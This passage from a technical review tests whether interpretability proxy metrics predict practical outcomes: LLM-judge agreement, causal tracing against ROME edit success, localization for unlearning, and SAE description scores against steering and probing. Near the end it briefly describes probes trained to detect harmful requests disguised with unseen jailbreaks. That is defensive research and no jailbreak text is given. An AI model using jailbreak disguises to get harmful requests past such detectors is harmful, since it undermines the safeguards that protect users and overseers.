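But the test is a narrow target measure, because the two new photographs come from the extremes of a unit's activity. When Zimmermann and colleagues took the photographs from around the 99th percentile in two of the networks, people's accuracy fell sharply. Some units that people understood well in the easy version were no longer easy to understand. Neither study tested whether understanding a unit helps anyone find a fault or change a network's behaviour.

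The units with the best scores may not be the most useful ones to understand. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel followed one network through training and found that its average MIS peaked after the first pass through the data, then fell as the network became a better classifier. They suggest that early in training, units detect simple things such as colours, which people recognise easily. They also warn that optimising for the MIS could produce networks that score well but remain hard to understand.

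Biessmann and Refiano found with masked faces that people's results and a machine's can differ on the same task. But their classifier was the model being explained, and it wasn't built to judge images as people do.

### Language models as judges and simulated users

A language model can take many human tests without special training. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used an odd-one-out test, in which the participant sees several short texts and picks the one that doesn't activate an SAE feature. Human accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 20% for guessing. Across 56 features, the Spearman correlation between human and language-model accuracy was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.91. The language model was usually less accurate than people, so its scores are more useful for ranking features than for estimating how well people understand them.

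Other studies use language models to grade written explanations. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had language models examine circuits, which are groups of network components that together perform a task. The networks were small, and the correct explanations were known in advance from how the networks were built. Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each description of a component with the correct one and rated it wrong, partly right or right. The lower rating counted.

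Two people rated a sample using the same procedure. Khan and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement: kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two raters agree 88% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76.

| What the raters judged | Agreement between the two people | Agreement between models and people |
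|---|---|---|
| Description of one component | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Description of the whole task | 0.96 | 0.80 |

On single components, the models agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people less well on whole tasks. The 68 component descriptions in the sample were four models' descriptions of the same 17 components, so they provide less independent evidence than descriptions of 68 different components would. The judges could also see the correct answer, which nobody has for an ordinary network.

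Kappa here measures agreement on single descriptions, but Khan and colleagues also used the judges' scores to compare the models that wrote the descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's component descriptions scored 0.59 on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6's scored 0.58, a gap too small for the human check to confirm. On a circuit from Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, three people rated eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct but only one of Gemini's. The judges may have been right about the artificial networks, but those scores poorly predicted which model would explain this real circuit better.

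Some studies rely on other researchers' measurements of how well language models agree with people. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, uses GPT-4o mini to score feature descriptions and cites an earlier paper's finding that such scores correlate with human judgments. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models as simulated users, likewise cites a 2024 study by De Bona and colleagues, though it stresses that simulated users don't replace people. But *XAI-Arena* (2026) notes that a model's performance as a judge depends on which model is used and how the prompt is worded, so a correlation found in one set-up may not hold in another.

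The study by De Bona and colleagues is also narrow. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), it covered one user study and checked whether language models reproduced that study's statistical effects, not whether they ranked explanations correctly. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* tests 14 models against five user studies and reports rank correlations, which are more relevant to someone choosing among explanations.

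A simulated user can misjudge people's accuracy and still rank explanations correctly, as long as its errors are similar for each explanation. Suppose people score 80% with explanation A and 70% with B. The simulated ranking is wrong only if the simulated user overestimates accuracy with B by at least 10 points more than with A. In the first SimEvals task, the simulated users overestimated people's accuracy by about 18 points in all three settings, so the order of the settings was unaffected.

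Healthcare research gives some idea of how often researchers check language-model judges against people. Of the 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 used no human experts for this check, 21 used one to four, and 15 used five or more. Only 13 studies reported Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of agreement. Interpretability research may differ, though some of its checks are also very small. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of SAEs for images, the table comparing a language model's scores with people's covers two neurons.

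*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticises researchers for checking a language model's agreement with human raters on a convenient sample, without justifying its size, and then discarding the human ratings. It proposes keeping the human ratings and using the model's ratings to make the human estimate more precise, much as Gao and colleagues do for translation.

Agreement can be far lower when there is no correct answer to compare with. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 32B as judges on five tasks outside interpretability, such as simplifying sentences and planning trips. Kendall's tau between their scores and human feedback ranged from 0.03 to 0.33. Both models are weaker than current ones, so newer judges may do better. But both did worst at predicting whether programmers had accepted a suggested code edit, the only target that recorded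 people's actions instead of their ratings.

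## Locating a fact and succeeding in editing it

Researchers can use interpretability to edit facts stored in a language model, and they can test this use without human participants. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing shows where to make the edit. They compared the tracing effect at a layer (the proxy metric) with the success of an edit at that layer (the target measure) and found that the two were almost unrelated.

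### How causal tracing works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's representation, which is a list of numbers. It does this using attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find which representations carry a fact. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Tracing takes three runs:

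1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and researchers save all its representations. GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restoration run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite the representation at one token and layer with the saved one.

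The tracing effect is the probability that the restoration brings back:

tracing effect = p(Seattle | noisy subject, restored representation) − p(Seattle | noisy subject).

Hase and colleagues divide the rise in probability by the total drop, so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. If restoring one place raised the probability to 0.42, the effect would be (0.42 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.45. They restore the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time, so a traced location is approximate. A layer's score is the largest effect among the tokens.

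Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in another model, GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one representation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

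### What a ROME edit changes

To test this idea, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. An MLP has two main weight matrices. ROME treats the second, W, as a memory that turns a key, a vector identifying the subject, into a value, a vector of information about it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key k\* by averaging the MLP's internal activity at the last token of "Space Needle" over about 50 short random contexts.
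2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it, while changing the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
3. Replace W with Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*) and C records how keys vary together in Wikipedia text.

Multiplying the new matrix by the Space Needle's key cancels the denominator and gives Ŵk\* = Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the memory returns the new value. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the scalar (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. This scalar is small for keys that have little in common with k\*, which is how ROME limits damage to other facts.

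### How the edits are scored

A good edit should change the answer to the original prompt, carry over to other wordings of it, and leave answers about similar subjects unchanged. Hase and colleagues measure these properties with three scores, each with a maximum of 1. In the table, p is the probability of "Paris" before the edit and p′ is the probability after it. The probabilities are made up.

| Score | Prompt | Formula | Example |
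|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | The original | (p′ − p) / (1 − p) | 0.02 to 0.97 gives 0.97 |
| Paraphrase | The same fact in other words | (p′ − p) / (1 − p) | 0.02 to 0.80 gives 0.80 |
| Neighbourhood | A similar subject, such as another Seattle landmark | 1 − \|p′ − p\| / (0.5 + \|p − 0.5\|) | 0.02 to 0.12 gives 0.90 |

In each formula, the denominator is the largest change possible from the starting probability, so scores are comparable between facts.

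The prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built from false statements. Using simpler scores that count successes, they found that ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one for 100% of original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases in GPT-2 XL. On neighbouring prompts, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases after editing, compared with 78.1% before. A form of fine-tuning (further training) that limits how much each weight can change did almost as well on original prompts but reached only 48.7% on paraphrases.

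They also edited at every layer and averaged the results over facts. Edits carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, which is among the middle layers where the average tracing effects were also large. They took this match as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

### Tracing effects and edit success

Tracing effects and edit success can match on average over facts even if tracing gives no information about any particular fact. For many facts in GPT-J, the tracing effect peaks in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet ROME edits at layer 6 usually work. Hase and colleagues therefore compared the two measures fact by fact. They edited 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, each at nine layers from the first to the last.

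At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. Facts with larger tracing effects at that layer were slightly harder to edit, but tracing effect accounted for less than 2% of the variation in editing success. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues then pooled the layers and used regression to predict the rewrite score from the layer, the tracing effect at that layer, or both.

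| Predictor | Variance in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once we know which layer was edited, the fact's tracing effect at that layer adds almost nothing to predictions of the edit's success. Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a localization method that sets representations to zero instead of restoring them. Tracing added 0.2 percentage points when they repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where a location should be most informative.

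### Editing problems closer to tracing

A standard edit inserts a false answer, whereas tracing restores the true one, so the mismatch might come from the choice of task. Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the editing problem that are closer to tracing. They used four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT (which spreads a similar edit over several layers), and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five.

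| Problem | Prompt | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added to variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard edit | Normal | Raise the probability of "Paris" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Raise the answer the model gave under noise | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Normal | Lower the probability of "Seattle" | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Normal | Raise the probability of "Seattle" further | 1.1 points |
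| Fact Forcing | Noisy subject | Raise the probability of "Seattle" | 3.2 points |

Fact Forcing is closest to tracing, because it has the same noisy input and the same goal. The noise seems to make the difference, since Fact Amplification has the same goal without it. But tracing added about 3 points only with fine-tuning, and with ROME it added 0.3. Nobody needs to edit a model so that it answers correctly when its input is noise. Erasing a fact is a practical goal, and knowing the fact's location ought to help, but tracing added almost nothing there.

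### Whether there was anything to predict

Nearly all the variance behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from ROME's failure at the last layer, so the figure doesn't show that the choice among the other layers matters much. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues publish imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 in rewrite scores. Scores of 0.98 at eight layers and 0 at the last would give 0.31. Edits at those eight layers almost always succeeded, which left little variation for any localization score to predict.

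A fairer test is how much tracing explains of the variance that the layer does not. The layer leaves only 5.3% of the variance in ROME's rewrite score unexplained, but it leaves much more for the other editing methods and scores.

| Standard edit | Explained by layer | Added by tracing | Tracing's share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, rewrite | 94.7% | 0.1 points | 2% |
| MEMIT, rewrite | 67.7% | 0.1 points | Under 1% |
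| Fine-tuning of one layer, rewrite | 75.6% | 0.2 points | 1% |
| ROME, paraphrase | 27.9% | 2.4 points | 3% |
| MEMIT, paraphrase | 24.6% | 2.3 points | 3% |
| ROME, neighbourhood | 1.1% | 0.5 points | Under 1% |

These results largely answer the objection. ROME's paraphrase scores had plenty of variation left to explain, and tracing explained only about 3% of it. Some of that variation is noise that no metric could predict, because each score averages only a few rewordings, with unrelated text placed before them. But even without noise, tracing would be a poor guide to which layer to edit if stronger tracing effects went with lower edit scores. When Hase and colleagues averaged the three scores for ROME, the correlation with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers.

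The regressions assume a linear relationship within each layer. A more direct test would be to edit each fact at the layer where its tracing effect peaks and compare the results with those from editing every fact at layer 6.

### Whether tracing is wrong about where facts are

Tracing could correctly identify where GPT-J stores a fact and still predict edit success poorly. Hase and colleagues think that tracing finds where representations carry a fact during a run, while an edit can succeed at any layer whose output can override that information. They hypothesize that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to.

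*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a more specific reason why an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't recall the fact. In its experiments, altering a single direction in an MLP's activity changed a model's answer to a factual question. Replacing the MLP's whole activity had no such effect, so the MLP probably did not normally supply the answer. A ROME edit is approximately equivalent to altering one direction, so the paper predicts that successful edits exist in many MLP layers, whether or not those layers recall the fact.

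There is separate evidence that tracing doesn't locate a fact in one layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper on a tool for exploring such edits, traced the Space Needle's location to layer 18 with one wording and layer 14 with another. Three prompts linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris led to layers 16, 12 and 20. These are only two facts, but such variation is a practical problem because a ROME edit must go into one layer and should work for every wording.

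If edits can succeed where a fact isn't stored, a successful edit is also weak evidence that researchers have found where the fact is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, demonstrated this with truthfulness instead of single facts. They trained a simple classifier on the activity of each of their model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads where it was most accurate.

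They first steered the model by adding a fixed direction to the heads' activity. Editing the selected heads worked far better than editing random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which seemed to strongly validate the localization. They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, 16 random heads often did as well as the selected heads, which did about as well as training the whole model to be truthful. When they edited single heads chosen at random, 5 of 24 also matched training the whole model, and the classifier was not especially accurate on any of those five.

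The localization score therefore predicted success only while the editing method was weak. Wang and Veitch studied one behaviour in one model, but the same problem could affect any study that tests a metric against editing success. A weak editing method may work only at locations that suit that particular method, and a strong one can work almost anywhere, which leaves no differences in success for the metric to predict.

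### Whether tracing is useless for choosing a layer

Hase and colleagues show that tracing is a poor guide to the best layer for editing an individual fact. Averaged over many facts, tracing results could still help researchers choose one layer for a whole model. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with pointing to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME does work better than at other tokens.

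Choosing a separate layer for each fact may bring little benefit anyway. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) edited facts at every layer of three models and compared each fact's best layer with the single layer that did best on average. The table shows rewrite accuracy for GPT-2 XL.

| Dataset | Best layer for each fact | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|
| ZSRE | 1.000 | 0.999 |
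| CounterFact | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| WikiRecent | 0.997 | 0.989 |
| WikiBio | 0.890 | 0.826 |

On three of these datasets, even choosing the best layer for each fact could add little more than one percentage point, so the ceiling that limits ROME's results in GPT-J applies here too. WikiBio leaves more room for improvement, but the layer chosen by causal tracing reached only 0.689. The gap on WikiBio was similar with Gemma3-12B, a newer model, where the best single layer reached 0.854 and the layer chosen by causal tracing reached 0.682.

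The comparison favours the best single layer, because Datta and colleagues identified it from the test results. However, they found that a layer that worked well on one set of facts usually worked well on others. They then developed a score based on gradients, which measure how the model's output would respond to small changes in its weights. For each layer, the score estimates how the gradients for the old and new answers interact. Layers chosen with this score gave better edits than layers chosen by tracing, so a score that takes little compute can help to choose a layer if it is closer to the editing task than tracing is.

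Tracing has predicted edit success better in some other kinds of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in missing words across a text instead of writing from left to right. Across groups of adjacent layers, average tracing effects had a Spearman correlation with edit success of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated. Two other localization methods also predicted edit success poorly in Dream. Both agreed closely with tracing in both models (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98), so agreement between the methods did not show whether they would predict edit success.

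*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that take speech as input, edits were better and more specific at layers and word positions with larger average tracing effects. It compares only a few layer sets and positions, so it supports using tracing to narrow the search for where to edit, but not to predict how well an edit to a single fact will work.

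*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers in models that handle both images and text. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time with tracing and 94.8% with the last three layers. Tracing had a larger advantage on a finer-grained test of whether edits generalise (75.0 against 70.9), but did worse on the matching test of whether they leave other knowledge unchanged (17.4 against 19.8).

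Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), a paper on an editing method, traces 100 facts in each of six models and edits the run of adjacent layers with the largest total effect. Given the mixed results elsewhere, testing edits at a few layers on a separate set of facts is a safer way to choose.

### Whether other kinds of localization help

The work on tracing does not settle whether a better way of locating knowledge would improve edits. Three later studies tested this with editing or unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model), and they disagree about whether a correct location helps. They compare whole methods or sets of weights instead of scoring each fact, so none of them shows that facts with higher localization scores get more robust edits.

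Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that because tracing selects components by their effect on the output, it may favour later layers that put a fact into the form of an answer. Editing those layers could block one route to the fact while leaving the knowledge in place. They instead looked for the layers that first retrieve the fact. For sports facts, they trained classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's representations, and chose the layers over which the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply.

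They then trained models to forget which athletes play basketball, allowing only the chosen components to change. The table shows how often the models still gave the right sport, so low values are better.

| Components allowed to change | Original type of prompt | Multiple-choice question |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Layers that retrieve the fact | 0.2% | 11.0% |
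| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| The whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

The three most successful choices score almost the same on the original prompts, but the multiple-choice questions show how much knowledge remained. In a related test, Guo and colleagues edited a model to assign different sports to selected athletes, then retrained it on the true sports of half of them. The model recovered up to 63% of the true answers for the other half after edits guided by tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the retrieval layers.

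This is good evidence that edits in different places can look equally successful but differ in robustness. It is weaker evidence for localization, because editing the whole model also did much better than tracing on the multiple-choice questions. In the retraining test, editing the whole model or even random components was competitive with editing the retrieval layers. Much of the retrieval layers' advantage over tracing may therefore come from avoiding a bad choice of components.

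All these comparisons are limited because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They taught two models facts about fictional authors, updating only a random 10% of the vectors in the MLPs' second matrices. They then removed the facts by changing either those vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere.

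The correct location gave no detectable advantage. Across four unlearning methods and both models, the balance between forgetting the target facts and keeping others was about the same, with every p-value above 0.3. Each comparison used only five random seeds, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but the average difference was at most 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that even a perfect localization score could fail to predict how well unlearning works.

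*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with a similar approach. The researchers trained models to memorise the personal details of invented people, again restricting which weights could store those details, and then measured how precisely unlearning methods targeted those weights. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct set shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight outside it, so targeting no better than chance scores 0.5.

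For email addresses in the smaller model, existing methods scored close to 0.5. The best of them, SimNPO, scored 0.515 but removed the addresses almost as well as a simple method that was told the correct weights to edit and scored 0.915. But when Boglioni and colleagues retrained the models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times for each forgotten person, the simple method leaked the fewest addresses. For phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as the simple method did.

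The two studies may disagree because they measured different outcomes. In *LACUNA*, knowing the location helped most against an attack to bring the facts back, but Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention without such an attack. Boglioni and colleagues' informed method also differed from SimNPO in its training objective as well as in using the location. Running the informed method on an equal number of wrong weights and then applying the same attack would show how much of its robustness comes from the location.

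## Feature description scores and success at steering

Steering pushes everything a model writes towards a chosen concept. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look well suited to this because they supply thousands of directions to add to a model's internal activity, and a language model can describe each one. If the description is right, adding the "cake" direction should make the model talk about cake. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a weak positive relationship between SAEs' description scores and how well they steer. They also reported that this relationship disappears once researchers select the features that steer best, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

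### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE takes a model's representation of one token, x. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, x is a list of 2,304 numbers. The SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained convert it into the activity of 16,384 features, h, and then rebuild x from those features:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and the two b vectors to minimise

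‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term sums the activity of all the features, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Other designs limit activity differently. For example, TopK keeps only the k most active features, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its activity exceeds a learned threshold. Each column of W_D is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction, and researchers steer by adding more of that column. Neither term of the objective measures how easy a feature is to describe or how well it steers.

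### How the description score works

Wang and colleagues took their description score from SAEBench. For each feature, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect passages of 21 tokens, some chosen because the feature is active in them and some at random.
2. Show a language model 15 passages in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and ask it for a short description.
3. Give the language model this description and 14 new, unmarked passages. Four come from the active group and ten are random. Ask it which ones activate the feature.
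4. Record the share of the 14 passages that it classifies correctly.

An SAE's score is the average over 100 randomly chosen features.

A fairly high score is easier to get than it looks. If the feature is inactive in all ten random passages, a language model that always answers "none" scores 10/14, or 0.71. The score also depends on how many features are active at once. When 50 of 16,384 features are active on each token, an average feature is active on 0.3% of tokens, and even if its activity is spread evenly, it appears in only about 6% of random passages. With 820 active features, that share could be as high as two thirds, and the description has to account for the feature's activity in all of those passages. Wang and colleagues did find that sparser SAEs tended to get higher description scores.

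A simple average over features also gives rare and common features equal weight, a problem that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified in 2025. Suppose an SAE has 990 rarely active features that score 0.9 and 10 features that score 0.5 but produce half of all the activity. The simple average is 0.896, but the average weighted by activity is 0.70, which better describes what someone would see when inspecting a typical sentence.

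### How AxBench scores steering

The steering score comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for methods of controlling language models. Researchers give the model an ordinary instruction, such as a request for advice, and add the feature's direction to its representations while it answers:

x_steered = x + α m v,

where v is the feature's direction, m is a measure of its usual scale, such as its maximum activity, and α is the steering strength. A language model then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it relates to the instruction and whether it is fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any rating is 0.

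| Answer when steering towards "cake" | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Steering score | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer that never mentions cake | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Fluent text about cake that ignores the instruction | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Good answer with an awkward mention of cake | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Good answer that works cake in naturally | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

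With the harmonic mean, a method cannot score well by leaving the model unchanged or by making it repeat one word. For each feature, Wang and colleagues used five instructions to choose the best of six steering strengths and five others to measure the score.

Because the ratings are whole numbers, any score above zero is at least 1. The average score on Gemma-2-2B was 0.133, so at most about 13% of steered answers scored above zero. Ratings for following the instruction stayed between 1.5 and 2, which suggests that most failures occurred because the answer did not contain the concept.

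### Whether description scores predict steering

Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They then compared the SAEs' rankings on the two scores.

| SAEs compared | Kendall's tau | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.298 | 0.16 to 0.42 |
| Same language model (average of 3 groups) | 0.327 | 0.22 to 0.46 |
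| Same design (average of 5 groups) | 0.258 | 0.02 to 0.40 |
| Same sparsity (average of 6 groups) | 0.165 | −0.03 to 0.36 |

A tau of 0.298 means that the description score orders about 65% of pairs of SAEs correctly, which is better than chance but a poor basis for choosing between two SAEs. The three grouped values average 0.25, which Wang and colleagues present as controlling for differences in model, design and sparsity. But each grouping holds only one of the three constant. For example, the 18 SAEs that share a design still differ in language model and sparsity.

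Sparsity probably accounts for part of the overall relationship, since tau is lowest among SAEs with the same sparsity, where the description score orders about 58% of pairs correctly. Reconstruction scores also suggest that sparsity plays a role. SAEs that explain more of the model's activity tend to have lower description scores (tau −0.41) and to steer slightly worse (−0.20), probably because an SAE with more active features reconstructs better but is harder to describe. Another reconstruction score, based on how well the language model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's output, has a tau of −0.24 with steering. Ranking SAEs from worst to best on this score would therefore order about 62% of pairs correctly, almost as many as the description score does overall.

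The relationship also changed with sparsity.

| Active features per token (approximate) | Kendall's tau | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 |
| 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
| 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 |
| 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 |

The downward trend is fairly consistent, so the description score may be more useful for very sparse SAEs. But each row contains only 15 SAEs and the intervals overlap, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

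In the October 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues labeled ranges from a permutation test as "confidence intervals" for these groups. The test shuffles the steering scores among the SAEs many times and records the values of tau that arise by chance. For the sparsest group, the range was −0.37 to 0.37, which doesn't contain the measured value of 0.54. This shows that 0.54 would be unusual if the scores were unrelated, but not how precise the estimate is. The 2026 version replaces these ranges with the actual confidence intervals shown above.

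### Why the two scores may agree or disagree

Both scores depend on the same written description, because the steering judge looks for the concept the description names. Suppose a feature reliably makes a model talk about cake, but its description is "words for round objects". The description will predict the feature's activity badly, and the judge will look for round objects and find none. Errors in descriptions can therefore lower both scores and create a positive correlation between them, even if the features are clear and steer well.

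Vague descriptions can have the opposite effect. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues give examples of features on which the two scores diverge:

| Description | Description score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| "the symbol 'pi' in mathematical expressions" | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| "words related to actions or processes in various contexts" | 0.57 | 1.32 |

They present the feature in the bottom row as one that steers well despite being hard to interpret. But almost any sentence contains words related to actions, so a judge could find the concept in an answer that steering had barely affected. In their sample of steered text, the model wrote about the Body Shop opening a branch. The symbol pi is easy to recognise but hard to work into most answers. The steering score therefore partly reflects how easily a concept fits into ordinary text, which has little to do with how well anyone understands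 the feature.

Sampling noise probably weakens the correlation too. If one feature in ten scored 1.3 and the rest scored 0, the average over 100 features would be 0.13, with a standard error of about 0.04. On Gemma-2-2B, the average scores of the five designs ranged only from 0.117 to 0.142, so the sampling error in one SAE's score may be as large as many of the real differences between SAEs. Scoring each SAE again with a different 100 features would show how much stronger the correlation might be without this noise.

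### SAEs against simple baselines

Even a description score that ranked SAEs perfectly would not show that any of them was worth using, because steering has alternatives that take less work, such as prompting the model to mention the concept. Description scores can't compare an SAE with a prompt, just as the overlap metrics can't score nearest images.

Wu and colleagues made that comparison for 500 concepts on two Gemma models. They measured how well each method steered and how well it detected a concept in text, using the area under the curve (AUC) for detection.

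| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature whose description names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT, a direction found from differences between pairs of texts | 0.712 | 0.127 |
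| Direction of greatest variation | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest ways to find a direction for a concept, subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. It beat the SAEs on both tasks. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, scored 0.615 on steering.

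Detection is also a poor proxy for steering in these results. A feature can respond reliably to a concept without causing the model to write about it. Across the nine methods in the table, detection and steering scores rank 22 of the 36 pairs in the same order. This gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.22, which is too low to distinguish from chance with so few methods. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's representations, is among the best methods for detection and the worst for steering. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected each concept in labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

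Two aspects of the benchmark put SAEs at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE features, and they acknowledge that poor descriptions explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores. Companies also train chat models to follow prompts, so prompting is an unusually strong baseline. Neither explains why SAEs still did worse than difference in means after Wu and colleagues chose features using labelled examples.

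SAEs have done no better as classifiers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained probes on SAE features and compared them with ordinary probes under several difficult conditions. The SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but did worse on average in every condition. Adding them to a set of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, they warn that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for performance on useful tasks. They also describe being misled several times by promising early results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

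Smith and colleagues chose a task where they thought SAEs might have an advantage. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on requests from other datasets, disguised with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features might avoid fitting accidental patterns in its training data and so work better on new data.

| Probe | Training data | New kinds of request |
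|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE feature | Poor fit | Much worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Good fit | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information the task needed. Description scores did not track these results, since restarting some features at random before the extra training could lower the scores while performance on the probing task still improved. Smith and colleagues suggest that the restarted features had not trained long enough to become clear, which would lower description scores even if the task didn't use those features.

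Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority, though they found SAEs fairly helpful for spotting accidental patterns in their datasets. The probing results cover one task and mostly one model, and they say they would not have changed direction on that evidence alone. Other groups' negative results on steering and probing also influenced them.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

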